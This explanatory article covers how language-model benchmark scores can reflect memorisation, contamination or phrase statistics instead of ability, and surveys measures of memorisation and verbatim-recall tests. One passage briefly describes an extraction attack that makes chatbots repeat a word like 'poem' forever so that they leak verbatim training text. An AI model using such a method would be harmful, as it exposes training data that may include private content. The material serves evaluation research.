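# Memorisation and Genuine Capability in Language Model Evaluation: Exact Recall, N-gram Similarity and Social Reasoning Tests

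## How language models are trained and tested

A language model is a computer system that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large models of this kind. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share that each model gets right. A model may answer a question correctly because the question and its answer were in the text it learned from, because that text contained many similar sentences, or because the model has the ability the test was designed to measure. Researchers call the first case memorisation, and often the second as well. Distinguishing either from the third requires some knowledge of how the models learn and how the tests work.

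### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most tokens in English are whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Their standard example of prediction starts with the words "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary simplified to four tokens, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

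These numbers come out of a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. The network first computes a raw score u for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Raw scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 yield the four probabilities above.

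Pretraining, the first stage of training, repeats this guessing game over an enormous amount of text. At each position, the network predicts the next token and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. If the next word is "all", a probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, while a probability of 0.95 would give only 0.05. The training program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

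A network can learn a surprising amount this way. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, completing "The square root of 4 is" could teach it some arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" could teach it a fact about literature. But the penalty depends only on the probability the network gives to the right token. The network can lower it by storing the sentence about the square root of 4, by learning that "2" often follows similar phrases, or by learning to compute square roots. Because pretraining rewards all three, test scores can be hard to interpret.

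After pretraining, developers train the network first on instructions paired with good responses, then on human preferences between two responses, and then on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

A model's training corpus is all the text used to train it. Most of this text comes from the web, largely through Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes snapshots of billions of web pages, and developers add books, Wikipedia and other curated sources. Pythia, a family of openly released models that researchers often study, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes as just under one pass over its corpus, the Pile. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, fifty times as many, and other models have reached tens of trillions. A person reading 250 tokens a minute, day and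 night, would need over 110,000 years to read 15 trillion. Nobody has therefore read the whole training corpus of a modern model, and people have to use computer searches or inference to find out whether it contains a given question.

### From predictions to answers

To produce text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token, so the same input always produces the same output. After "So long and thanks for", it picks "all". Sampling instead picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it picks "all" 44% of the time and "that" about 8% of the time. Most systems sample because greedy text tends to be dull and repetitive.

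Temperature sampling lies between the two. The program divides every raw score by a number τ, the temperature, before applying softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, τ = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy, and τ = 10 gives each of the four tokens a probability of roughly a quarter. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, that sampling brings out passages of the training corpus that greedy decoding misses, so a search that uses only greedy output will undercount memorised passages.

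The text that a user supplies is called the prompt. The model answers a question by continuing this text. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", the token "Charles" is very likely to come next, followed by "Darwin", because the corpus contains many questions followed by answers and a lot of text about Darwin.

A prompt can also contain a few solved examples before the question. For instance, if a prompt gives three English words with their German translations and then a fourth English word, the model will often translate the fourth. In this process, called in-context learning, the model performs a task from examples in the prompt, with no further training. Its weights don't change, so the examples have no effect after the conversation ends. Some of this may not be learning in the usual sense, since examples with wrong answers can still raise a model's score. Jurafsky and Martin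 conclude that the examples mainly convey the task and the format of the answer. Researchers still disagree about how much of in-context learning is recall of the training corpus, a question that *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tries to settle.

### Scoring a multiple-choice test

A benchmark item is a single test question, usually with a short context, a set of answer options and a record of which option is right. The example used from here on comes from SocialIQA, a benchmark of about 38,000 questions on everyday social situations. *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, which was built with the help of crowd workers. In this item, Alex has just prepared some food and spills it all over the floor, which leaves a huge mess. The question is what Alex will want to do next. The options are "taste the food", "mop up" and "run around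 in the mess", and the right one is "mop up".

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compares two common ways to get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The tester can list the options in the prompt under the letters A, B and C and see which letter the model makes most probable. Or the tester can leave the options out, place each answer in turn after the question, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer texts. The second method suits weaker models, which often do no better than guessing when they have to pick a letter.

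It also needs a correction for length. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of them at most one, so long answers tend to lose to short ones whatever they mean. A usual remedy is to take the logarithm of the probability and divide it by the number of characters. Some made-up numbers for the Alex question show how much can hang on this:

| Answer text | Log-probability | Characters (with leading space) | Log-probability per character |
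|---|---|---|---|
| mop up | −7.0 | 7 | −1.00 |
| taste the food | −13.5 | 15 | −0.90 |
| run around in the mess | −25.3 | 23 | −1.10 |

The model's answer is the option with the highest number. The correction changes that answer from "mop up", which is marked correct, to "taste the food", which is marked incorrect.

Real models show such effects on whole benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gu and colleagues scored Llama 3 70B at 93.7% when it picked letters and 69.0% when they compared answer texts. For SocialIQA, they recommend dividing by the number of characters, mainly because this gave the best results across 15 models, and they advise running both the letter and text methods and keeping the better score. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on the tester's choices, even without memorisation.

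The score is accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly. The floor for comparison is the chance rate, which is 33.3% on SocialIQA because each question has three options. On a sample of 1,000 questions, a program guessing at random will nearly always score within three points of that rate. Sap and colleagues measured human accuracy at 84.4% on 900 of the test questions.

Scores between chance and 100% somewhat overstate how many items a model can answer without guessing, because some guesses are correct. If a model answers a share k of the items correctly without guessing and picks at random among the three options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/3. Gu and colleagues measured 46.4% for Pythia 1B and 78.9% for Llama 3 70B. Under this simple assumption, the models answered about 20% and 68% of the items without guessing. The formula does not show how they arrived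 at those answers.

### N-grams and contamination

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words. The sentence "Alex spilled food on the floor" has six words and therefore four 3-grams:

- Alex spilled food
- spilled food on
- food on the
- on the floor

A text of m words has m − n + 1 n-grams. The earliest practical language models worked only by counting n-grams. To estimate how likely "want" is after "I", such a model divides the number of times "I want" occurs in its corpus by the number of times "I" occurs. In a small collection of restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use, this is 827 out of 2,533, or 0.33. A counting model can make good guesses about the next word without understanding anything about restaurants, which is why n-grams come up so often in arguments about memorisation.

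A short run of words such as "on the floor" appears in many unrelated documents. Long runs are much less likely to recur by chance, because people keep making up new sentences, and even the whole web is too small to give useful counts for most entire sentences. If the same long run appears in both a test question and a training corpus, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Developers use a test set to estimate how a predictive system will perform on new cases, so they are supposed to keep it separate from the training data. Contamination occurs when benchmark items, or close copies of them, appear in the training corpus. A model's score may then overstate how well it would do on questions that were not in its training data.

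This failure is hard to avoid with web-scale corpora. A benchmark is useful only if other researchers can run it, so its makers put it online, typically with the answers. Other people then copy it into their own software, discuss it on web pages and print sample items in papers. Sap and colleagues put the Alex question on the first page of their paper, with a tick beside "mop up". Jurafsky and Martin's chapters, which are free to download, reproduce questions from several well-known benchmarks, some with answers. A crawler that collects billions of web pages is likely to collect this material too. Filters that remove duplicate pages reduce the number of copies, but one can remain.

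Niu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that found contamination levels from 1% to 45% across widely used benchmarks. They also doubt that anyone can rule out contamination completely for an ordinary benchmark, even with access to the full training corpus, because there is so much text to check. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot check the corpus at all because the developers do not disclose what is in it.

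### Three models that answer "mop up"

Imagine three models that all meet the Alex question and all choose "mop up".

The first model, the recall model, has a training corpus that contains the question itself with the right option marked, perhaps because a crawler picked up the 2019 paper. The second, the phrase model, has a corpus that lacks the question but contains thousands of sentences in which somebody spills soup, milk or paint and then mops the floor, so "mop up" is a likely phrase after a text about a spill. The third, the ability model, can infer what people want from what has happened to them. Alex made the food to eat it, but it is now dirt on her floor, and a person in that position wants the floor clean.

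Each of them gets the mark. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, draw a similar three-way division and argue that accuracy by itself does not reveal which kind of process produced an answer. One of their examples comes from another benchmark, CommonsenseQA. Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the right option is "populated areas". The association between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick it out, with no need to think about Sammy. (They call this sort of success "comprehension", which is confusing, since it is close to what the phrase model does.)

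The three models' scores diverge when the questions change. Suppose all three score 80% on a three-option benchmark. The recall model could reach that score if 70% of the items were in its corpus and it guessed randomly on the rest, since 0.70 + 0.30/3 = 0.80. On newly written questions it would fall to 33%. The phrase model would still do well on new questions about ordinary spills. But if Alex's insurer has asked her to leave the kitchen alone until somebody has photographed the damage, "mop up" is the wrong answer, even though it is still the phrase that goes with spills. On a set of questions like that, the phrase model could score below chance. The ability model should stay near 80% on all of these questions.

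Real models probably use a mix of methods. A model may recall one item, rely on familiar phrases for the next and work out a third, and nobody can tell from a score of 80% how many correct answers came from each method. Xiong and colleagues list how to separate useful generalisation from memorisation among the field's open questions.

How a model gets its score matters because people use the score to predict what the model will do elsewhere. Sap and colleagues, for example, introduce SocialIQA by mentioning an assistant that should infer it must call for help when an elderly person falls. The phrase model might handle an ordinary fall, since people write about those fairly often. The recall model scored just as well on the benchmark, but it could respond correctly only if that exact situation was in its corpus.

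## What it means to solve a task from memory

Niu and colleagues define memorisation broadly. They say a model solves a task from memory if it succeeds because "the exact prompt-answer sequence is present in pre-training data", or because that data contains other text "with similar n-gram statistics". They contrast both cases with "the model genuinely acquiring the corresponding ability". Their example is the ability to understand social situations, which a model may lack even when it answers SocialIQA questions correctly.

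By this definition, the recall model and the phrase model from the previous section are both memorising when they answer "mop up", and the ability model is not. It is odd to count the phrase model as answering from memory, because it was never trained on the Alex question, and in everyday English nobody remembers the answer to a question they have never seen. The n-gram clause still makes sense because it avoids crediting a model with understanding when it has only learned which phrases go together. But the definition does not specify how long the n-grams should be or how much similarity is enough.

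### Recalled questions and recalled answers

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, had used narrower categories. They studied systems that learn to answer factual questions from thousands of question-answer pairs, and they sorted the test questions of three benchmarks by what the training pairs contained. Some repeat a training question in slightly different words. Others are new but have an answer that also occurs in the training pairs. The rest are new questions with new answers.

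A program can find repeated answers by matching text, but people had to identify the repeated questions. For 1,000 test questions from each benchmark, annotators looked through up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any paraphrases. They found at least one for 28% to 34% of the test questions. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" appeared in the training set as "who played pink in the movie the wall". The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers on one of the benchmarks, Natural Questions, whose questions come from a search engine.

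| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, known answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (looks up Wikipedia passages) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B (language model, no lookup) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (smaller language model, no lookup) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour program | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

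The nearest-neighbour program only finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns its answer, yet it did slightly better than BART. BART almost never gave a right answer that was missing from its training pairs, so its overall score of 26.5% is not evidence of a modest knowledge of many subjects.

Memory may not explain the whole drop across the columns. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be rarer among the new answers, so questions with new answers may also be harder. Sorting questions by what the training set contains also cannot show how a system arrived at any particular answer.

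### Having a text and using it

The word "because" is the hardest part of Niu and colleagues' definition to test, since a text can be in the corpus without contributing to the answer. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that counts from 1 to 1,000. Some web page surely contains that sequence, but a model that has learned to count would produce it anyway.

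A model can store an answer without using it. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in blanked-out words, on Wikipedia text mixed with copies of 1,000 labelled test sentences. The sentences came from SST-5, a benchmark that labels sentiment on a five-point scale, and another 1,000 were kept out of the training text. The researchers measured what the model had stored by blanking out the labels and comparing how often it filled in the right one for sentences it had and had not seen. They then measured what it used by training it further on the task itself and comparing its accuracy on the same two sets.

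With 200 copies of the benchmark in the corpus, the storage gap reached 60 percentage points and the accuracy gap almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, the storage gap was 15 points and the accuracy gap less than one. When all the copies came in the first third of training, the accuracy gap rose to as much as 17 points and exceeded the storage gap, so the blanked-label test had missed memories that affected the answers. The models and corpora were small by current standards, and the percentages probably won't carry over. But the results show that finding an item in the corpus, or even traces of it in the model, doesn't necessarily explain a correct answer.

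### Both at once, or neither

A model can both remember a question and be able to solve it, though the definition contrasts memory with ability. It may have read the Alex question and also be able to work out what Alex wants. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, therefore ask what the model would have answered if the item had not been in its corpus. For example, a model might take a test of 100 questions, 30 of which were in its corpus, and get all 30 of those right. Contamination has added three marks to its score if it would have got 27 of them right anyway, and 20 marks if it would have got only 10.

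Dropping the 30 questions doesn't always fix the score. In simulations, Wei, Li and colleagues found that it works when contamination is random. When the contaminated questions are the hard ones, the remaining questions are too easy, and the corrected score is still too high.

Recalling an answer can also require some ability. Most of the repeated questions that Lewis and colleagues found differed from the training question by only a word or two, but in a sample of 100 pairs, they judged that 5% required more sophisticated language understanding to match. In one pair, the test question was about the North Sea island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived, while the training question described the island as the site of Aidan's monastery and the namesake of a 1970s folk-rock band. A system that links those two questions and returns "Lindisfarne" is recalling the answer, but making the link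 takes some understanding of language.

A model can also succeed without memory or understanding. Suppose the wrong options in some benchmark tend to be longer than the right ones, and a model learns to pick the shortest. It will answer "mop up" for Alex without having seen the question before, drawing on phrases that go with spills, or understanding anything about Alex. The questions that Lewis and colleagues class as having known answers allow a similar trick. A system can treat the answers in its training pairs as a fixed list and choose the one that suits the type of question.

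It seems better to accept that some successes, such as those that rely on these shortcuts, fall outside the definition. If we stretched the n-gram clause to cover them by letting "similar n-gram statistics" mean any regularity in text, everything a language model does would be memorisation, because pretraining consists of learning such regularities. The contrast with ability would then disappear.

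### Training with and without a text

The causal reading of "because" has a precise version. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a text x as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = mean of M(f, x) over models f trained with x − mean of M(f, x) over models f trained without x

M(f, x) measures how well model f does on x. For the Alex question, let M be 1 if a model picks "mop up" and 0 if it picks anything else. Each mean is then the share of models that get the question right, and random guessing would give 0.33.

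Suppose 90% of the models trained with the question get it right, and 85% of those trained without it do. The counterfactual memorisation is 0.05, and nearly all of these models would have answered "mop up" whether or not the question was in their corpus. Now suppose the shares are 90% and 35%. The score is 0.55, and models that never saw the question do barely better than guessing. Testing a single model that had seen the question could not distinguish the two cases, because in both it would have a 90% chance of answering correctly.

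Feldman (2019) introduced the formula in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* for labels in classification tasks, and considered a label memorised when the difference exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5. By that standard, models memorise the Alex question in the second situation but not in the first.

However, a low score does not establish that a model has the ability. The phrase model also does well on the Alex question without having seen it, so a group of phrase models would be expected to produce a figure of 0.85 too. The comparison tests the exact-sequence clause of the definition but not the n-gram clause. Testing the n-gram clause in the same way would require removing every text about spills and mopping and training again. The new models might well fail on the Alex question, but that would not distinguish the phrase model from the ability model, because the removed texts are also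 those from which a model could learn what people want after a spill.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the score for whole documents in three collections of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles, using next-token accuracy as M. For each collection, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. They compared many models because two training runs differ by chance far more than a single document can explain.

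Unusual texts, such as tables, pages in several languages and articles in capital letters, scored highest. News reports of particular events came next. Automated articles about stock options, which differ only in the company and the numbers, scored below 0.04, because a model can learn the pattern from any of the others. The most difficult documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not predict them.

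### Copies that stay behind

Repetitive texts can score low even when models recall them. If five web pages carry the Alex question with the odd word changed, removing one page leaves four, so the models trained "without" the question have still been trained on near-copies of it. A pair of shares like 0.90 and 0.85 might therefore come from models that recall the question well. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in their news collection, where the number of near-duplicates and counterfactual memorisation had a correlation of −0.39 among the roughly 38,000 articles with at least one near-duplicate.

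In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 versions of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came in groups of five that shared the same question, and in each group four of the answers had one token replaced at random.

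| Type of record | Effect of removing the record on the loss | Similarity of the model's output to the true answer (BLEU, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 |

The loss is the −log p penalty from pretraining. Removing a record from a family had only about a third of the effect of removing a unique record, but the models reproduced the answers in the family records about five times as well. Someone who looked only at the removal effect would have concluded that the models had memorised the family records less.

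Meeus and colleagues recommend looking at the influence of every training record on the record in question. A unique record's own influence was on average nine times the next largest. For a record with near-duplicates, it was only 1.3 times as large, so a low ratio reveals near-duplicates. A tester could then remove the whole family of similar texts at once, but would have to decide which texts belong to it. A version of the Alex question with one word changed is obviously a copy, and a version in which Sam spills soup probably is too. A blog post about somebody who drops a lasagne and fetches the mop is the kind of text the n-gram clause describes. Neither the formula nor the definition determines where exact-sequence recall becomes reliance on similar text.

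### A stricter threshold

Ghosh and colleagues think counterfactual memorisation still counts too much as memorisation. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both memorise a German paragraph. The German speaker could guess many of the words from knowing the language, and so has less to memorise. Ghosh and colleagues think the right baseline is the best a learner could do on a text from knowledge of the language alone.

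Their measure, contextual memorisation, uses the loss at each pass through the training data. Without the text in the data, the loss on it first falls, as the model learns the language, and later rises, as the model overfits to other texts. Contextual memorisation begins only when the loss with the text drops below the lowest point that the loss without it ever reaches. The score is the size of the gap as a share of that lowest loss:

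contextual score = (lowest loss without x − current loss with x) / lowest loss without x

Counterfactual memorisation, in their version, compares the losses with and without the text at the same pass. Suppose the loss without the text is 0.65 after two passes, 0.50 after three and 0.70 after four. With the text, it is 0.55 after two passes and 0.20 after four. After two passes there is already some counterfactual memorisation, since 0.55 is below 0.65. But the model would have reached 0.50 one pass later without the text, so by the contextual measure it has only learned a little sooner what it would have learned anyway. After four passes the counterfactual score is 0.71 and the contextual score is 0.60. The contextual score can never be higher than the counterfactual score, because it uses the lowest loss without the text, which cannot exceed the loss at any given pass.

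Ghosh and colleagues tested the measures on artificial languages with grammars they wrote themselves, so the models could not have learned anything about them from web pages. They trained 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. In one experiment they followed three strings, one common, one less common and one rare. A simple cut-off counts a string as memorised once its loss falls below 0.2. By this measure, the model memorised the common string after 6 passes, the less common one after 10 and the rare one after 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures gave the reverse order. A common string shares more grammar rules with the other strings, so a model can predict it fairly well without having seen it and takes longer to improve on that prediction.

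What counts as memorised in the same training run can therefore depend entirely on the measure. Benchmark testers want to know whether a model does better on an item than learning from everything else would have allowed, and the contextual measure seems to come closest to showing this. But it has the same trouble with near-duplicates, and it requires even more information because somebody has to record the losses throughout training.

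### Doing it without hundreds of models

Zhang and colleagues trained models with about 112 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has over 3,000 times as many, so training 400 versions of it to study the Alex question would be impractical. Ghosh and colleagues avoid some retraining by using an unseen string of the same frequency in place of the one they would otherwise remove. That works in an artificial language, where they know how often each string should occur, but it is much less clear what could stand in for a SocialIQA question.

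Developers can train far fewer models if they don't need a score for each item. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 and 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair were trained on the same corpus, except that one was also trained on extra texts, including items from several benchmarks. The researchers inserted each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, after deleting 7,540 documents that matched the extra texts, which removed many existing copies. Because the number of copies was random, averaging over many items can replace averaging over many models. For the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The effects of contamination were weaker when the same copies were spread through 500 billion tokens.

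Wei, Li and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately insert some test items into the training corpus at known rates, then use them to calibrate a detector for the rest. Ten examples were enough to calibrate the simplest detectors. Given one contaminated and one clean item, these detectors could pick out the contaminated one almost every time if the corpus held 64 or 256 copies of it. With a single copy, they were right only 52% to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. For many ordinary benchmark items, the number of copies may well be closer to one than to 64.

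A method from February 2026 needs no retraining at all. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split a training text into a beginning p and a continuation s. They count the text as memorised if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability that the model gives to the continuation after its true beginning. P(s) is its average probability after other beginnings, estimated from 5,000 random samples of the training data. The tester sets the thresholds m and n. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", it may just be producing a popular placeholder name. The ratio of P(s | p) to P(s) is then low, and the text does not count as memorised even if the corpus contains it.

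To check the metric, Tiwari and colleagues selected 50 passages from Wikipedia and retrained a small model without each one in turn. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual score. They then applied the metric to Llama and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters. Of the sequences that would count as memorised based on high probability alone, 55% to 90% failed the ratio test. Even in a collection of passages that each occur only once in the corpus, about 40% failed the test.

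These results are a good reason to distrust high counts of memorised text. However, Tiwari and colleagues did not design their method for benchmark answers, and it doesn't transfer well to them, because a correct answer should depend on the question. If a model gives "mop up" a probability of 0.2 after the Alex question and one in a million after a random stretch of web text, the ratio is 200,000. The most strongly memorised example they list for short names scores about 4,000. The recall model, the phrase model and the ability model could all produce a ratio as large as 200,000, so the metric would classify understanding as memorisation. It also needs a new threshold for every model, and the team has not yet adapted it to models that have gone through the later stages of training, as most chatbots have.

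### Memorising in order to generalise

Classical learning theory treated memorisation as the opposite of generalisation, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) recounts. On this view, a model that stored its examples was fitting noise and would do badly on new ones. Neural networks did not always behave this way. As the blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues pointed out about a decade ago that image-recognition networks could memorise completely random labels for a large set of pictures, but the same kinds of network generalised well when the labels were real.

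Feldman's 2019 paper argues that good generalisation can require memorisation. Real data has a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare. In a training set of n examples, many of the rare kinds appear exactly once. The learner may be unable to work out the label of such an example from the rest of the data, so it can only store the label or get it wrong. Storing the label helps if the kind makes up roughly one in n cases, because it will come up again, but gains nothing if the kind is so rare that it will practically never recur. The learner cannot tell which is true from a single example, so it has to store the useless labels to get the benefit of the useful ones.

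In Feldman's model this becomes an inequality:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong

The error added by each example the learner fails to fit, τ, depends only on how common the different kinds are and on the number of training examples, n. With 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind in the training set. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points higher than necessary.

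For a social example, suppose a corpus contains a single account of a wedding where guests smash plates and leave the pieces on the floor until morning for luck. A question then describes another such wedding and asks what the hosts will want to do about the floor. Familiar phrases and the general rule that people want clean floors both favour sweeping up, but a model that has stored the account can correctly answer that the hosts will want to leave the pieces until morning. The account would get a high counterfactual score, since models trained without it would have no information about the custom, but the model has used it to answer a question that wasn't in its training data. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* adds that storing exceptions can protect the general rule. A model that stores the penguin as a special case doesn't have to distort what it has learned about other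 birds.

Feldman's theorem is about labels in classification and assumes that a stored example helps with others of its kind, so it does not show that a language model has to store whole passages of text. But Ghosh and colleagues found something similar for text generation. At the point in training where their models did best on unseen strings, the models had already memorised some of the training strings by the contextual measure, and nearly all of them in a language whose strings were highly varied. Some of that memorisation was unnecessary, because when the researchers temporarily left out strings that the model had already learned, memorisation fell and performance on unseen strings stayed the same or improved.

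Memorised benchmark items, however, seem to do little to improve the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. In the Hubble experiments, models that had read some of the test items were mostly no better than their twins at the remaining items of the same benchmark. On WinoGrande, a test of working out whom or what a sentence refers to, they were worse. The researchers had inserted some WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions. When they tested the models on the same items as sentences with a gap to fill, accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose. Magar and Schwartz noticed a similar conflict between memorisation and performance on new sentences when they repeated the final stage of training from different random starting points. Two of the three runs that made most use of the stored labels were also among the three worst on unseen sentences.

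## Exact-sequence recall

The most direct way to test for exact recall is to give a model the start of a passage from its training corpus and see whether it completes the passage word for word. Unlike measuring counterfactual memorisation, this requires only one trained model, and developers often include it in the reports they publish with new models. The test has several versions, which can give very different results for the same passage.

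### What counts as recall

A passage is discoverably memorised if the model, given its beginning, reproduces the rest exactly. Testers usually prompt the model with 50 tokens from a training document, use greedy decoding, and compare the output with the document's next 50 tokens, about 37 words of English.

A passage is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training corpus could write a prompt that makes the model produce it. The prompt need not be related to the passage. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers made chatbots depart from their usual behaviour, for instance by asking them to repeat the word "poem" forever, and obtained up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as typical queries produce.

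With greedy decoding, a passage either appears or it doesn't. The underlying probability is more informative. For a prompt p and a continuation y of ℓ tokens, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given everything before it:

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(y_ℓ | p, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9. Sampling then produces a 10-token continuation 35% of the time and a 50-token continuation only 0.5% of the time, while greedy decoding always produces both. But if one correct token has a probability of 0.45 and a wrong token has 0.50, greedy decoding never produces the passage, while sampling could produce it in up to 45% of attempts.

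Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore defined (n, p)-discoverable extraction, where p now stands for a probability. A passage qualifies if n independent samples from its true beginning have a probability of at least p of including the exact continuation. All n samples miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the condition is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) solves this for the number of samples:

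n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

The 50-token continuation above has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 580 samples. With greedy decoding and n = p = 1, the definition reduces to ordinary discoverable memorisation.

Near-verbatim versions instead accept an output within a few edits of the original, for example five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in a continuation of 50. A model that reproduced the whole Alex question but changed the name to Sam would fail an exact test and pass a near-verbatim one.

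### Comparing with text the model cannot have seen

All of these definitions can count text that the model never memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* by asking a chat version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training corpus, to repeat passages from Wikipedia. It repeated 70.1% of the passages from its corpus exactly, and 70.6% of passages written after its training ended.

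More serious methods can fail in the same way. One searches by computer for a string of gibberish that makes a model output a given quotation, and counts the quotation as memorised if the gibberish is shorter than the quotation. With a slightly relaxed success criterion, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce both a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method can't show that it did.

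Their remedy is a matched comparison:

1. Choose the candidates, which are passages known or suspected to be in the corpus.
2. Collect N controls, which are passages of the same source, format and length that the model cannot have seen.
3. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding rule and the acceptable rate of false positives before looking at any scores.
4. Score candidates and controls in exactly the same way, for instance by the probability of the true continuation.
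5. Claim that a candidate is memorised only if hardly any controls score as high.

"Hardly any" has a precise meaning, given by a conformal p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If the two highest scores among 19 controls are 0.04 and 0.01, a candidate that scores 0.20 is above all the controls, so its p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A candidate that scores 0.02 is below one control, so its p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A tester who accepts a false-positive rate of 5% would claim memorisation for the first candidate but not the second.

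The formula works because an unseen candidate passage, chosen in the same way as the controls, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it comes top by chance one time in 20. No candidate can get a p-value below 0.05 with so few controls. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls. With the 5,000 that Cooper and colleagues used, a candidate has to beat the fifth-highest control. The resulting false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls they might have drawn. For 95% of such sets, the true rate lies between 0.03% and 0.21%.

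Because this method compares texts under a single model, it needs far less compute than measuring counterfactual memorisation, but its accuracy depends on how well the controls match the candidates. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for some unrelated reason, the threshold is too low and the test produces too many false positives. The threshold can also be too high, because some controls contain old text that the model has seen, and the test then misses real cases.

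### Ten tokens or fifty

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when its training data ended, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long. With greedy decoding, the results were:

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the rate |
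|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The floor is the rate at which the same test flags passages that the model cannot have memorised. With 10-token continuations, the test flags 7.54% of training passages, but the floor is about a quarter of that, so testing only training passages would overstate memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the floor is only 0.04%, and it comes from a single control that turned out to contain text from before the cut-off.

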